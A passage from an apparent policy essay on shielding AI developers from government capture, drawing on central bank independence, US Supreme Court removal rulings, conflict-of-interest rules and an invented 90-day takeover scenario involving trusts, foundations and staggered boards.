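Governments can also wait for a vacancy and appoint an ally. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) studied 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 economies since 2000. Economic growth rose temporarily after politically motivated changes, which helps explain why they tempt politicians. Long-term inflation expectations rose only when the political appointee also held unorthodox views, so a loyal but conventional appointee may attract little notice. Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan report in *Populism and central bank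 independence* that populism is associated with weaker legal protection for central banks but not with dismissals of governors, so counting dismissals would miss much of the damage.

An AI developer would probably be harder to protect than a central bank. Statisticians publish inflation figures every month, and investors react within minutes if a central bank seems to be giving in to the government. Outsiders would have no comparable figure for detecting that a developer had weakened a safety test for a minister.

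### Slaughter and Cook

The US president can now dismiss most of the officials whom Congress tried to protect from dismissal. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The law allowed her removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and he alleged none of these. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection was unconstitutional because people who exercise the president's executive power must answer to the president.

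The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent Congress had relied on to create independent commissions. The ruling would very likely apply to an American AI regulator that wrote and enforced rules. The president could probably also fire at will the commissioners who would vote the public's shares under Bernie Sanders's bill. A body that only tested models and published results might still be protected, since the court left open how far its rule reaches beyond executive power.

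The majority's argument deserves some weight. Voters can punish a president for what an official does if the president can dismiss that official, but an official protected from removal may depend mainly on friends in Congress instead.

On the same day, the court treated the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, differently. The Fed's seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025, Trump tried to dismiss governor Lisa Cook over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before joining the board. She denies it, and *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (Rugaber, 2026) reported that no one had charged her with a crime as of mid-October 2026.

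In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Cook could stay on as a Federal Reserve governor while her lawsuit continues. The majority held that judges can review whether a president really has cause to remove a governor, and that the threshold is substantial. It depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and whether it bears on the governor's duties. Otherwise, the majority reasoned, a president could use any past misstep as a pretext for removal, and governors would know this when they voted. But the court decided the case on the narrow ground that Cook had received no proper notice or chance to respond. It said it "need not fully demarcate the contours of 'cause' today", according to Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings*.

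Within weeks the White House tried again to remove Cook, sending her a letter on 5 August that gave her 21 days to answer, according to Central Banking's *Trump renews push to sack Fed governor Lisa Cook*. In October the administration set up a committee of inquiry made up of Trump's top economic adviser and two other Trump appointees. Cook's lawyers refused in November to take part and called the committee a façade for a decision already made, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The hearing is due on 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026).

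Cook has kept her seat for more than 15 months since Trump first tried to remove her, which is a success for removal protection. But that success has been expensive, and it rests on a single vote and on the Federal Reserve's unusual history. Removal protection also doesn't stop a government from investigating officials or replacing them when their terms end. The Justice Department tried to investigate Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, over his testimony about a building renovation, and dropped the case after a judge threw out its subpoenas. Trump got a new chair, Kevin Warsh, when Powell's term in that role ended.

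### Other limits on officials

Published criteria make it harder to invent a reason for punishing one company. Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires ministers to publish how they expect to use their power to review takeovers, and to announce each final order, but they can still write the criteria broadly. In 2022 they ordered the investment firm LetterOne to sell a broadband company, and in 2024 the High Court upheld the order, giving ministers wide latitude on security. Such criteria probably protect companies better from officials' personal grudges than from their mistaken fears.

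Judicial review works when judges act before the company gives in. In April 1952, President Truman seized most of the American steel industry to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him in less than eight weeks because Congress had not authorised the seizure. Courts can also protect companies from indirect pressure. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the justices unanimously held that officials may not coerce insurers and banks into punishing a group for its views. But courts often defer to the government on national security, and the two Anthropic rulings show that the outcome can depend on which statute officials use.

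A legislature can also require a vote before the state takes shares in a company. France's constitution allows nationalisation only by statute. The US government, by contrast, acquired its stake in Intel without a new vote in Congress. Requiring a vote prevents the government from buying shares quietly and forces a public debate, but it offers little protection when the head of government's party reliably controls the legislature.

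Conflict-of-interest rules deal with people who hold positions in both government and a developer. The simplest rule is a ban on holding both at once, which would have made Paul Christiano choose between his two jobs. Recusal is milder, but it lets the person keep both positions. US criminal law already bars federal employees from working on matters that affect the finances of an organisation they help to direct, although their agency can grant a waiver.

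Waiting periods limit which jobs people can take after they leave a post. Former Fed governors may not work for a bank in the Federal Reserve System for two years unless they served a full term. A similar rule could cover trustees and evaluators, though it might put off some good candidates. The weak point in all such rules is how they define a post. In September 2025, Stephen Miran joined the Fed's board while on unpaid leave from chairing the president's Council of Economic Advisers. A ban would need to cover posts from which someone is on leave, unpaid advice and promises of a later job.

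### Money, countries and staff

A developer with thousands of customers can afford to lose one, even the government. But customers who also sell to the government may leave as a precaution, as some of Anthropic's customers considered doing. The share of revenue that depends on the government, directly or through its contractors, is therefore a better measure of exposure than the number of customers.

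A developer that rents computing power from three American cloud companies is safer from a dispute with any one of them, but all three need contracts and goodwill from the US government. Renting from a data centre in the Gulf shifts part of that dependence to a Gulf government, and the United States may still control exports of the chips.

Offices and data centres in several countries help a company keep operating if one government acts against it, but they also give more governments something to seize, as the split at Nexperia showed. Countries might restrict the export of a model, so a copy abroad is useful only if it was there before the dispute and local staff can run it.

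Staff can refuse to build what a government demands, or resign. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let it lapse. Other companies took over the work, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Refusal is more credible when staff have savings, can join competitors, and keep their shares if they leave. This safeguard depends on the judgement of employees, who may side with the government or with a popular chief executive. Resignations will also hinder whoever is in charge less as AI becomes able to do more of the work.

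### Ninety days: an invented case

A hypothetical developer has nine directors. A trust elects five of them and can replace them at any time if four of its five trustees agree. Five outside bodies each appoint one trustee. Ordinary shareholders elect the other four directors, two each year, and can remove them early only for cause. The company has 1,000 ordinary shares, and a protective foundation can give itself 1,000 additional votes. The company breaks even on revenue of $1 billion a month and has $3 billion in cash.

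A national strategy office wants five directors of its own choosing within 90 days.

In the first 25 days, the office buys 300 shares from investors. The foundation then takes its 1,000 votes, which cuts the office's share of the vote from 30% to 15%. Even if the office bought every ordinary share, it would only tie with the foundation. Without the foundation, only two seats would still be open at the next annual meeting because directors' terms are staggered, and ordinary shareholders never elect more than four of the nine directors. If the country requires legislative consent for state shareholdings, a court could also freeze the office's votes.

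From day 26 to day 45, the office presses the trustees. An official tells one trustee, who runs a health charity, that its government grant is under review. Another hears that a promised ambassadorship may go to someone else. Both agree to support new directors, but the office needs four trustees to agree, and the other three refuse. One of those three logs the call, and the company publishes the log a week later. The two who gave in can't choose their colleagues' successors, because outside bodies do that, but they can stop the trust from dismissing any director the office later wins over.

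From day 46 to day 75, the office threatens the company's contracts. It demands that the five trust directors resign and the trustees accept its replacements. Otherwise the government will stop buying from the company and tell its contractors to do the same. Direct sales bring in $50 million a month and sales to contractors another $250 million. If the company lost both and its costs stayed the same, its cash would last ten months. If it had only $200 million in the bank, the money would last about 20 days, and the directors might well give in before a judge had read the court filings.

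The company sues, and after a month a court blocks the order to contractors because no published law allows it. The government can still take its own business elsewhere, so the company keeps losing $50 million a month, which it can afford for years. If the court had sided with the government, the directors would have had nine months left to find other customers. A threat to the company's main cloud supplier could have been worse. A second supplier would have helped, unless officials had threatened it too.

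Between days 76 and 90, the government's party passes a law that gives a public commission five seats on the board of every developer above a certain size, regardless of the developer's charter. The trust, the foundation and the staggered terms can't prevent this, because a charter has legal force only as far as the law allows.

American companies once had more protection. In 1816 New Hampshire tried to take over Dartmouth College by enlarging its board from 12 trustees to 21 and having the state fill the new seats. The Supreme Court ruled in 1819 that the college's charter was a contract, which a state could not rewrite. States responded by reserving the right to change the charters they granted. Delaware's company law now makes its own later amendments part of every company's charter. The constitutional ban on impairing contracts never applied to Congress.

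A government with enough votes can pass a new law within ninety days. On a single Saturday in April 2025, Britain's parliament passed a law letting ministers direct the running of steelworks, to stop British Steel's Chinese owner from closing the company's blast furnaces. An independent board also doesn't protect a company that needs the state's permission to exist. Private shareholders chose 20 of the 25 directors of the Second Bank of the United States, as the Supreme Court recounts in *Trump v. Cook*, but President Jackson didn't need those directors' support to veto the renewal of the bank's charter in 1832.

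The developer's remaining protection is constitutional. A court could require fair compensation, or strike down a law that punished a company for its speech. Such a ruling may only delay the government. In January 1982 France's Constitutional Council rejected a law nationalising banks and industrial groups, mainly because it paid the owners too little. Parliament passed a more generous version within four weeks. The US Constitution also forbids laws that punish a named party without trial, but in 2018 the D.C. Circuit rejected a claim by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, that Congress had broken this rule by banning its products from government systems.

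If the new law is public, applies to every large developer and leaves the courts free to review it, passing it could be the democratic control that supporters of public ownership want rather than capture. Which of the two it was would depend on how the commission's directors used their seats.

### The cost of strong entrenchment

Every device that keeps a government from taking control also protects managers who should be replaced. Airgas is the best case for defenders of these devices, because its board turned down $70 a share and sold the company for $143 a share less than five years later. Other boards have used the same defences to keep poor managers, and studies conflict on whether staggered boards lower a company's value on average.

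At an AI developer, entrenchment could harm the public as well as the shareholders. If trustees grew careless about safety, or a founder came to share a minister's aims, strong entrenchment would protect the capture it was meant to prevent. In the invented case, if the new law kept the old removal rules, those rules would also protect the commission's directors from the next government.

Central banks face a version of this problem. Eijffinger and de Haan argue that someone should be able to penalise a central bank that misses the goals in its mandate, and that publishing its decisions is not enough. A developer could entrench its purpose and the method of choosing directors, while leaving executives easy to dismiss. Its charter could let a court remove a trustee for serious misconduct, and make the entrenched rules expire after ten years unless shareholders and trustees renewed them. But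 a patient government could then wait and apply pressure when the rules came up for renewal.
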